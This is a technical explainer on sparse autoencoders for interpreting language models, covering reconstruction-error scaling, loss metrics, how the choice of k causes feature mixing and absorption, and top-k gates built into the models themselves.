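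To test this, they made 150 artificial surfaces that varied separately in curvature and in intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move along the surface. They trained top-k SAEs with k = 32 and 256 to 4,096 latents on each. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as the number of latents increased, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error left at 4,096 latents, curvature alone explained 51% and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error.

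The evidence from real models is weaker. Zaher and colleagues measured 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google had released for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Higher L0 gave lower error throughout the network, but the benefit of extra width differed between layers. They could estimate the remaining error at only six layers, because only those had SAEs of enough different widths. Within each model, the remaining error was larger at layers with more curvature and a higher intrinsic dimension. Six layers are too few to establish the explanation, especially since Google's training budgets also varied with width.

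The second term is also not a strict mathematical limit. At k = 1, the formula gives it a value of about 0.27 for any dictionary width, but the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues imagine, with one latent for every possible vector, would have no error. The formula must therefore fail at some width, though not at one that anybody could train. If activation vectors pointed evenly in all directions of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space, a dictionary would need more than 10³⁸³ latents to keep every vector's squared error below 10% of its squared length at k = 1. Real activation vectors are much less spread out, so the true number is smaller, but the calculation shows how slowly the error would approach zero as the dictionary widened.

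Even a perfect version would explain nothing, because each latent would represent a whole state of the model rather than a part shared with other states.

### Curves on current models

Recent open models show the same diminishing returns from width. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B with an average of 32 active latents per token. The table gives the best fraction of variance explained that they observed for each width and number of training tokens:

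| Latents | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 |

With 1.28 billion tokens, each doubling of the dictionary width adds 2 to 3 percentage points of explained variance. The fitted ceiling is 0.760, so if the fit is right, about 24% of the variance would stay unexplained at this L0 even with unlimited width and data. Most of these results come from single training runs, and the ceiling is extrapolated from SAEs that reach 0.720 at best.

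The same L0 can also leave quite different amounts of error in different language models. Gao and colleagues found that, at k = 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family need wider SAEs to reach the same error. Koriagin and colleagues' results on Alibaba's Qwen3 models fit this finding. With 32,000 latents and k = 32, SAEs explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

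### When error and downstream loss diverge

Reconstruction error treats every direction in activation space equally, and the rest of the language model doesn't. For a small error $e = x - \hat{x}$, the shift in the model's next-token distribution is approximately

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \hat{p}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top G\, e, \qquad G = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\, J$$

where J describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in x. The squared error is just $e^\top e$, so the two scores diverge when e points in a direction that G shrinks almost to zero or greatly magnifies.

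In practice, reconstruction error and downstream loss often move together. When Gao and colleagues kept L0 fixed and varied only the width, both the KL divergence and the cross-entropy difference followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. But at an L0 of 128 and the same reconstruction error, top-k SAEs had a lower downstream loss than SAEs with other activation functions.

The power law also stopped holding when Gao and colleagues changed k after training. As k rose well past its training value, reconstruction error became much worse but downstream loss worsened less, so reconstruction error alone would overestimate the damage. Much of the added error was presumably in directions that later layers respond to weakly.

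An SAE can also explain much of the variance in a model's activations and still harm the model's predictions. In SAEs that He and colleagues trained on Qwen3-1.7B, the variance explained in the residual stream stayed substantial at every layer, but the SAEs' ability to preserve the model's performance dropped markedly in layers 2 to 4 and gradually recovered in later layers.

One cause of misleadingly good reconstruction scores is massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few entries of the activation vector on certain tokens, often the first one. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how it handles everything else. If the direction holds a share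 $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it nearly perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside it} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan's top-k SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, with k = 64, explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. They then trained new SAEs with this direction removed and added it back to the reconstruction. At the same k, the new SAEs degraded the language model by up to 44% less.

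This probably affects the GPT-4 results much less, because Gao and colleagues scale every activation vector to length 1 before giving it to the SAE, which they note reduces the weight of the first tokens. A score of 99.96% on unscaled vectors therefore can't be compared with a score of around 70% on scaled ones.

Researchers can also train SAEs directly on the downstream effect. After ordinary training, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs on a weighted combination of the squared error and the KL divergence. They wanted the SAEs to learn latents that matter for the model's predictions as well as for reconstructing its activations.

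### Why 98.2% recovered can still be a large loss

Downstream loss also needs a sensible baseline. For the 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE, recovering 98.2% of the loss sounds very different from matching the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, but both figures describe the same SAE.

The same increase in loss can look small as a percentage of the loss recovered but large when converted to training compute. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that GPT-4 normally has a loss of 2 nats per token (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) and that replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 12. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of the 10-nat difference leaves the loss 0.18 nats too high. Language models improve slowly as their training compute grows, so a difference of this size can correspond to most of the compute in a training run.

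Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure, which compares the damaged model with a working language model. It is the more informative of the two, but it is based only on average loss, so it doesn't mean the SAE has captured 10% of what GPT-4 represents.

Because loss recovered is nearly always close to 100%, it also makes differences between SAEs look small. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two SAEs with about 64,000 latents on Qwen3-8B, trained on random samples of the same size. Loss recovered was 0.984 at an L0 of 86 and 0.987 at an L0 of 170. The difference is only 0.003, but the unrecovered loss fell from 1.6% to 1.3%, a reduction of about a fifth.

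### Which comparisons are fair

A comparison between two kinds of SAE is fair if they have the same L0 and width and were trained on the same data from the same layer of the same model. Otherwise, a lower error may have nothing to do with the gate or the training method.

Koriagin and colleagues compared SAEs with unequal L0. At 32,000 latents, their top-k SAE with k = 32 explained 68.1% of the variance, while a JumpReLU SAE explained 76.3%. The JumpReLU SAE had about 100 active latents per token, so Koriagin and colleagues rightly don't conclude that its gate is better. Matching L0 exactly is often hard when one method doesn't let the researcher set it. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by interpolating on logarithmic scales between the SAEs they had trained.

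A wider dictionary gives the encoder more combinations of latents to choose from, even at the same L0. There are about 2⁵²² ways to choose 32 latents from 1 million, and about 2⁶⁵⁰ ways from 16 million. The choice of latents alone can therefore carry about 128 more bits of information about the activation vector in the wider SAE. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths unfair for this reason. Their formula is still useful for predicting how much error a wider SAE would have, but lower error isn't evidence that the wider SAE has better latents.

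A narrower SAE can reconstruct better than a wider one if it is trained on more data. In the Llama results above, 128,000 latents trained on 128 million tokens explained less variance than 32,000 latents trained on 1.28 billion. Training both SAEs on the same number of tokens doesn't fully correct for this, because wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE 16 times wider needs about six times as many.

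The variety of the training data matters separately from its amount. Koriagin and colleagues trained two SAEs with 16,000 latents for 128 million tokens each. The one trained on a new activation vector every time explained 63.9% of the variance, while the one trained on the same 1 million vectors 128 times explained 58.0%. This gap is nearly as large as the gain from widening the dictionary eightfold at their largest training budget.

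Reconstruction also varies by layer. With the same width, L0 and number of tokens, Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs explained 71.3% of the variance at layer 5 of Llama-3.1 8B, 68.1% at layer 15 and 69.7% at layer 25. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends that researchers record how they centred and scaled the activation vectors, how long the decoder directions are, and whether latents can have negative strengths. It also recommends reporting sparsity, reconstruction and downstream loss separately, since each can change without the others.

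Even in a fair comparison, a dictionary with the correct features can do worse on the sparsity–reconstruction curve than one with incorrect features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show.

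## How does the choice of k change what the latents mean?

Training with a different k produces different directions, so k affects what the latents represent as well as how many are active. Gao and colleagues trained top-k SAEs with many combinations of width and k on GPT-2 small and scored the latents on several measures. Wider SAEs generally did better on all of them, but the effect of k depended on the measure.

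### Which k do the quality measures favour?

Gao and colleagues tried to explain latents with Neuron to Graph, a program that describes each latent with short token sequences in which some positions can hold any token. The descriptions were generally most accurate for SAEs with many latents and a small k. Gao and colleagues also replaced the latents' actual activations with the ones these descriptions predicted, decoded the result and ran the rest of GPT-2 small on it. Downstream loss was lower for SAEs with more latents and a smaller k.

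Gao and colleagues probed the latents with 61 classification tasks. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on every latent separately and kept the best result. Scores improved as k rose and then got worse. These classifiers use each latent's value from before the gate, so their results don't depend on whether the latent reaches the top k on a given token. The changes with k must come from what the encoder learned in training.

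Larger values also did better on ablation sparsity. If a model's computations are sparse, removing one natural feature should change the predictions for only a few tokens. Gao and colleagues removed one latent at a time and recorded the change v in the output score of every token in the vocabulary, over a stretch of 16 positions. They then computed

$$\text{share affected} = \frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert_1}{\lVert v\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

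where V is the size of the vocabulary and T = 16. If the ablation changes m scores by the same amount and leaves the rest alone, this gives m/(VT). Removing a latent affected 10% to 14% of the scores by this measure, compared with 60% for removing a single entry of the activation vector. The effects became sparser as k rose.

Both trends reversed at k = 512, which is close to GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. An SAE with so many active latents can do well by learning the k directions along which activation vectors vary most and keeping many of them on for most tokens. Gao and colleagues found such dense latents from about k = 256. The token-pattern test also became unreliable. It gave misleadingly good scores to an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512, because many of the latents were active on so many tokens that describing them was trivial.

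The token-pattern result is only weak evidence that a small k gives purer latents. Neuron to Graph can express only very simple patterns, so a latent for an abstract topic would score badly even if it responded only to that topic.

### Why a small k mixes features

When k is too small, training can lower reconstruction error by putting parts of several features into one latent's direction, which is called feature mixing.

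In one example, two features, A and B, have perpendicular unit directions $d_A$ and $d_B$, and each has strength 1 when present. The gate keeps one latent per token, which is always A's latent when A is present. B is also present on a fraction q of the tokens with A. If A's latent has the correct direction, the reconstruction misses B whenever both are present, so the average squared error on tokens with A is q.

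Now let the latent's direction be $d_A + c\,d_B$. When B is present, the reconstruction is short of B by 1 − c. When B is absent, the reconstruction wrongly contains an amount c of it. The average error is

$$E(c) = q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$$

Its derivative is 2(c − q), so the error is lowest at c = q, where it equals q(1 − q).

| Share of A's tokens that also have B | Error with the correct direction | Lowest error with mixing |
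|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

At q = 0.5, mixing halves the error, but A's latent no longer represents A alone. The SAE adds half of B to every token with A, including the half of those tokens where B is absent. With a second slot, mixing no longer reduces the error, because B's own latent can add B when B is present, so the best c is zero.

The amount of B mixed into A's latent can also be negative. If the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ already adds an amount p of B to every reconstruction, the best amount to mix in is c = q − p. When the offset is close to the average activation vector, p is roughly how often B occurs overall, so c is positive if B occurs more often than usual alongside A, zero if the two are independent, and negative if it occurs less often.

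In the extreme case, every token has exactly one of A and B. An offset of $d_B$ and a latent along $d_A - d_B$ then reconstruct all of these tokens perfectly. Tokens with B don't need this latent, so the gate can use the slot for another feature.

Negative mixing could affect many latents, since most pairs of concepts rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might pick up a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature because texts about one rarely mention the other. The reverse of a feature's direction may not represent anything in the language model.

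### Toy models with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activation vectors. They knew the true features and the average number present per vector, which they call the true L0. They mostly used BatchTopK SAEs, which let them set the average L0 directly, even to a non-integer value.

Their smaller model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, is positively correlated with the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of $f_0$ but no component of the other three.

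When the correlations were negative, the same four latents gained a negative component of $f_0$. Without correlation, the latents did not mix features. The mixing grew as L0 fell further below 2, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features.

The larger model has 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature is present 34.5% of the time and the rarest 5%, and the true L0 is 11. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and the latents for common features were affected most.

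Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the correct features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, which had the wrong latents. The trained SAE had lower error throughout the range below the true L0, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents bore little relation to the features. A researcher who used a sparsity–reconstruction curve to choose between the two would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

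The curve is still useful for measuring how well a method meets its training objective. But when L0 is too low, the dictionary that best meets that objective differs from the dictionary of true features.

### The two theorems

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the experiments with two proofs. Both assume perpendicular features, an encoder that is the transpose of the decoder, and no offset.

One theorem covers two features, two latents and a single slot. In the worked example, feature A is present alone on 40% of inputs, A and B are present together on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. The correct dictionary has an average error of 0.4. If A's latent instead points along a mixture of three parts A to two parts B, the error drops to 0.154. This is a bigger improvement than the halving in the derivation above because the encoder row tilts too, which raises the latent's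 score when B is present and so adapts its strength to the input.

The other theorem allows any number of features and any k. Suppose latent i is sometimes active on inputs where feature j is present but the gate has cut off latent j. Tilt $d_i$ slightly toward feature j, by an amount ε. The expected loss then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j]$$

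where P is the probability of such an input, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features on it. All strengths are positive, so the loss starts to fall as soon as the latent tilts. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and gradient descent will leave it even if training starts there.

This formula favours only positive mixing, but the trained SAEs showed negative mixing between negatively correlated features and none between uncorrelated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the correlation determines the sign, but the product of two positive strengths can't be negative. The mismatch probably arises because the theorem leaves out the offset, which the trained SAEs have. As the derivation above shows, an offset is enough to produce all three patterns.

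The theorem's condition also holds for an ordinary top-k gate whenever any input has more than k features. Setting k to the average number of features does not avoid this, because many tokens will have more than the average. The toy SAEs could recover every feature at the true L0 because BatchTopK can keep more latents on some inputs than on others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to top-k SAEs, which they did not test separately. But a top-k gate keeps the same number of latents on every token, so it may well mix features even when k equals the true L0.

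### When k is too large

Too many slots cause a different problem. Suppose each token has either A or B, and the gate keeps two latents. Three latents along $d_A + d_B$, $d_A - d_B$ and $d_B - d_A$ can reconstruct everything:

$$d_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A + d_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A - d_B)$$

$$d_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A + d_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_B - d_A)$$

The error is zero and all strengths are positive, yet none of the three latents matches a feature. Latents along $d_A$ and $d_B$ would also have zero error, so the training loss does not favor them. With one slot, only the correct latents reconstruct both kinds of token perfectly.

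In the 50-feature model, an SAE with an L0 of 18 learned similar mixed latents, though many others were correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that setting L0 too low is perhaps even worse than setting it too high.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily further training can undo them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps, and trained for 5,000 more. The SAE that started too high learned the correct features, but the one that started too low still had many wrong latents at the end. At a low L0, training rewards mixed latents, and the SAE apparently gets stuck with them.

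Some training methods, such as Makhzani and Frey's, start with a large k and lower it to prevent dead latents. The toy result suggests that lowering k is also safer for the quality of the latents than raising it, as long as the final k is not too low.

### Looking for the right k in a language model

Nobody can count the true features in a language model's activation vector, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions become more alike. They measure this with the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

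$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

Suppose latents i and j contain components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same extra feature and are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so weak mixing changes it very little. Random directions in 768 dimensions already have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.029. Giving every latent a component of 0.2 along one shared feature would raise this average by about half, while a component of 0.1 would raise it by less than 5%.

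Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b over a range of L0 values, and compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing performance on more than 100 tasks. On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that. In both models, the sharp rise began just below an L0 of about 200, and probing performance peaked at around 200.

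They put the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma at about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE latents, have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that researchers usually set L0 too low.

If they are right, this would also affect steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour. A mixed latent would change several features at once, sometimes in combinations that never occur in real text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain why SAE-based steering often disappoints, but they don't test it.

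The paper acknowledges several limits of $c_{\text{dec}}$. Its minimum can be so broad that it is better for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, especially low ones, than for finding the best one. It doesn't track probing results perfectly, particularly at high L0. It also requires training a series of SAEs with different L0 values. An automatic search for L0 during training worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The paper recommends using $c_{\text{dec}}$ alongside probing where possible, and argues that the case for it is strongest in fields such as biology, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

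There may be no single right value of k, even for one SAE. At layer 12 of Gemma, some latents looked cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others looked more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. Gao and colleagues noticed something similar in GPT-2 small. The two most frequently active latents, which track a token's position in the text, seemed like they should have been active even more often, and the top-k gate was probably suppressing them.

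The figure of 200 also depends on the test. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma-2-2b that respond to a token's first letter. The cleanest were in SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results, because the pattern varies by letter.

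The two studies used different SAEs and different tests. The first-letter test scores a single latent, while the probes in the later study could combine 16, which could partly compensate for impure individual latents. Tests with paraphrased text also provide evidence against a large k. The evidence for mixing at very low L0 is strong, but these results don't justify using 200 as a general target.

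### Beyond perpendicular features

The toy features are perpendicular, whereas features overlap in a language model that uses superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated both experiments with overlapping features. In the five-feature model, the latents still mixed features according to the sign of their correlations, with more noise. With the 50 features in 40 dimensions, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was still lowest at roughly the true L0.

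The overlap may be much greater in SAEs trained on real models. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries learned from language-model activations have highly similar directions, which violates standard conditions for recovering a sparse code. It attributes this to strong correlations in the activations. However, correlation between features also leads an SAE to mix them, which makes its directions more alike. The similarity may therefore come partly from the SAE and not from the language model's own features.

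The toy SAEs also have one latent for every feature, which is probably unrealistic. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with fewer latents than features merges correlated features, which they call feature hedging. The effect gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. As in the one-slot derivation, it happens because A's latent can reduce the error by including some of B when B has no latent of its own. They consider it almost certain that SAEs on language models have too few latents and that the features are correlated.

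Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only 25 latents on their 50-feature model. The 25 most common features have a true L0 of 7.6, and the latents were cleanest when the SAE's L0 was near that value, but they still contained parts of the features that had no latent. The best L0 therefore depends on the width of the SAE as well as on the language model, and in a narrow SAE no choice of k removes mixing completely.

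A larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, suggests the same. It has 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, with overlap, correlations and hierarchies in which one feature can occur only if another does. On average, 34 features are present at a time. SAEs with 4,096 latents and L0 values from 15 to 45 never fully recovered the features. The benchmark scores each latent by F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). The best SAE design reached about 0.88 out of 1, while classifiers trained on labeled activation vectors averaged 0.97. Strengthening the correlations raised the variance explained and slightly lowered F1, as expected if SAEs improve reconstruction by mixing correlated features.

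All of these tests assume that every feature is a single direction. If some features in a language model have a more complicated shape, the tests don't show what the right k would be, or whether there is one. *SynthSAEBench* also relies on guesses about the number of features and the strength of their correlations. The tests are most useful as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails on data made to suit it is unlikely to do better on a language model.

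### Feature absorption

Sparsity can distort latents in a second way, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named feature absorption. It happens when one feature always comes with another. Every time the token "short" appears, for example, the feature "starts with S" is present too. With correct latents, this token needs two slots. An SAE can save one by adding "starts with S" to the direction of the "short" latent and switching the general latent off for this token:

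| Latent | When it is active | Direction it adds |
|---|---|---|
| General | The token starts with S but is not "short" | "starts with S" |
| Specific | The token is "short" | "short" + "starts with S" |

The reconstruction is unchanged, and a top-k gate can use the free slot for another feature, which lowers the error. In the worked example for the theorem on two features, B occurs only together with A, so one latent along $d_A$ and another along $d_A + d_B$ reconstruct every input perfectly with a single slot. The error is 0, compared with 0.4 for the correct dictionary and 0.154 for the mixed latent.

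Unlike feature mixing, which gives a latent the wrong direction, absorption can leave the general latent's direction exactly right but keep it from activating on some tokens where it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues saw this in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features were independent, an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered them perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the arrangement in the table, and its latents for the other two features remained correct.

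The same pattern occurred in Gemma-2-2b. In a public SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, one latent appeared to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on the token "short", but a latent for variants of that word did. This second latent was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually does on its tokens, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

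To check that the model used this contribution, they ablated the latents one by one while the model was naming the token's first letter. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect nearly vanished. So the model did rely on the first-letter information, and the SAE had moved it into a latent that seems to be about only one word.

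For a broader test, they trained ordinary classifiers to recognise first letters and looked at tokens that a classifier got right but all the main latents for that letter missed. They counted a case as absorption if ablation showed that one other latent was clearly the most important and that latent was at least slightly aligned with the classifier's direction. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including top-k SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B, and was more common in wider SAEs and those with a lower L0. Their count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active.

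A wider SAE is less prone to hedging, because more features can have their own latents, but it also has more specific latents that can absorb general ones. Raising k reduces the pressure toward both problems, but only until k exceeds the number of features active in the input.

In one SAE, two latents responded to tokens starting with "L", one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. Such splitting is more common at low L0, but it does little harm because a researcher can find both latents and use them together. Absorption is harder to notice. The general latent fails to activate on particular words, and a researcher who looks only at the tokens where it is active will never see these exceptions.

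Across the public Gemma SAEs, first-letter latents had high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and low precision and high recall when L0 was high. *SynthSAEBench* found the same trade-off with features that were known exactly. With a small k, an active latent is fairly good evidence that its concept is present, but an inactive one is poor evidence that the concept is absent.

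## What happens when the gate is built into the language model itself?

An SAE describes an already trained language model. Some researchers instead put the gate inside the language model and train the model with it. The model then computes with the gated values, so there is no original vector to rebuild and no reconstruction error.

Sparsity can still make predictions worse, but the effect now appears in the language model's own cross-entropy loss, which rises if the gate removes something useful for predicting the next token. Papers often report this loss as perplexity, which is $e^{\text{loss}}$. A model with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

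*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba et al., 2025) gives a good reason to accept this drawback. When an SAE has no latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher can't tell whether the SAE missed the concept or the language model never represented it separately. SAEs trained from different random starts also learn different latents. Neither problem arises if the sparse units are part of the model itself. However, the researcher has to train a new model and still check whether each unit stands for a single feature.

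### Gating the MLP for speed

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Its first matrix computes a score for each of N neurons, an activation function is applied to the scores, and its second matrix turns the results into a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. This is the same shape as an SAE's encoder and decoder, and a top-k gate fits in the same place:

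$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained models of this kind at Google to save computation. They had noticed that ordinary MLPs with a ReLU become sparse without any gate. In T5-Base, a Google model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, about half of the neurons were active on a typical token before training and about 3% afterwards, or roughly 90 of the 3,072 neurons in each MLP.

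A gate with k = 64 therefore forces only a little more sparsity than T5-Base develops anyway, which helps explain why Li and colleagues found that a T5 with this gate came close to the accuracy of an ordinary T5. In the 3-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell by around 0.3% at k = 128. The gate also made text generation about 10% faster in an 11-billion-parameter T5, although current chips are poorly suited to skipping scattered zeros.

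These tests covered accuracy, speed and robustness to noise, so they leave open whether the gated neurons are easier to understand.

### Gating the hidden state

Takahashi and colleagues put the gate on the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. They trained models with 8, 16 or 24 layers and a hidden state of 1,024 or 2,048 entries, on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The gate keeps k = 64 entries in every layer except the last two, which stay dense. In an 8-layer model, perplexity on held-out text was 19.40 with no dense layers and 16.13 with two.

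They introduce the gate gradually. If f is the layer's activation function, entry i of the hidden state becomes

$$y_i = \begin{cases} f(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ \alpha f(x_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where α falls from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training. Makhzani and Frey lowered k during training, whereas here k stays fixed and the entries outside the top k fade out.

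The paper describes the accuracies of the gated models as "largely on par with the baseline". Its own results for the 24-layer models don't support this:

| Test | Chance | Dense, width 1,024 | Gated, width 1,024 | Dense, width 2,048 | Gated, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | – | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| WikiText perplexity | – | 15.99 | 25.93 | 11.73 | 21.98 |
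| LAMBADA accuracy | – | 31.61 | 33.32 | 38.81 | 35.11 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 56.27 | 30.51 | 64.06 | 32.62 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 24.06 | 22.61 | 29.52 | 21.42 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 32.11 | 25.95 | 37.49 | 27.90 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 21.80 | 23.60 | 25.40 | 27.80 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 48.93 | 49.57 | 53.20 | 52.33 |

The last five tests are multiple choice. At width 1,024, the dense model scores at about chance on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, so these tests can't show whether the gate did harm. The dense model does clearly better than chance on ARC-Easy, which has school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The gated model loses most of that advantage on both. Only LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, gives the claim real support, and only at the smaller width.

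At widths 1,024 and 2,048, the gate raises perplexity enough that a 24-layer gated model does slightly worse on held-out text than a dense 8-layer model of the same width. The dense 8-layer model has a perplexity of 14.67 at width 1,024. The gate raises perplexity more on WikiText, which comes from a different source than the training data. At width 1,024, the increase is 62% on WikiText, compared with 27% on held-out text from the training source.

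A wider hidden state makes up for some of this. With 8 layers, a gated model of width 2,048 reaches a perplexity of 12.32, better than the dense model of width 1,024. But it answers only 33.7% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, compared with 50.0% for the narrower dense model. Even at width 8,192 the gated model reaches only 39.1%.

Most of the cost doesn't seem to come from the small value of k. In the 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity was 16.13 at k = 64 and still 15.81 at k = 512, when the gate keeps up to half of the entries. In terms of loss, about four fifths of the damage at k = 64 was already there at k = 512. ARC-Easy accuracy at k = 512 was only 31.1%. (Some accuracy figures in this comparison are probably copying errors. The row for k = 128 repeats the dense model's accuracies on all six tests.)

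The position of the gate may be the reason. Later layers can't recover what a gate removes from the hidden state, but a gate inside an MLP limits only what that MLP adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest unchanged.

### What the gated entries respond to

To measure how selective an entry is, Takahashi and colleagues work out what share $p_d$ of its total response goes to each token d in the vocabulary, and then compute the entropy:

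$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

An entry that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. In the 24-layer gated models, the average entropy was between 6 and 7 in every gated layer. In the dense model, it was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers, dropped sharply in layers 5 to 7, and rose again to 8 or 9 near the output.

This entropy is an imperfect measure of monosemanticity, because a unit that responds to an abstract topic across many different words has a high entropy even if it is perfectly monosemantic, while one that responds to two unrelated words has a low entropy. The formula is also valid only for non-negative responses, and the values in a dense hidden state can be negative, so the comparison with the dense model is only approximate. A second measure, semantic entropy, is based on how similar an entry's top tokens are to each other, but it is low whenever the similarities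 are all about equal, even if the tokens are equally unrelated.

Interventions provide more direct evidence. Adding a constant to entry 894 in layer 22 made the model continue "Once upon a time" with text about a power plant and engines, which fits the researchers' label for that entry, "work". Boosting a "number" entry produced a stream of number words with hardly any grammar. These entries clearly affect the output, but they are a few examples chosen for their low semantic entropy.

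The clearest advantage over SAEs is that a concept is easier to follow through training. Entry 894 keeps its position in every layer and at every checkpoint. Early in training it responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, and later it did so in nearly all layers. With SAEs, a researcher would have to train one for each layer and checkpoint and then match the latents across them.

### The Sparse Transformer

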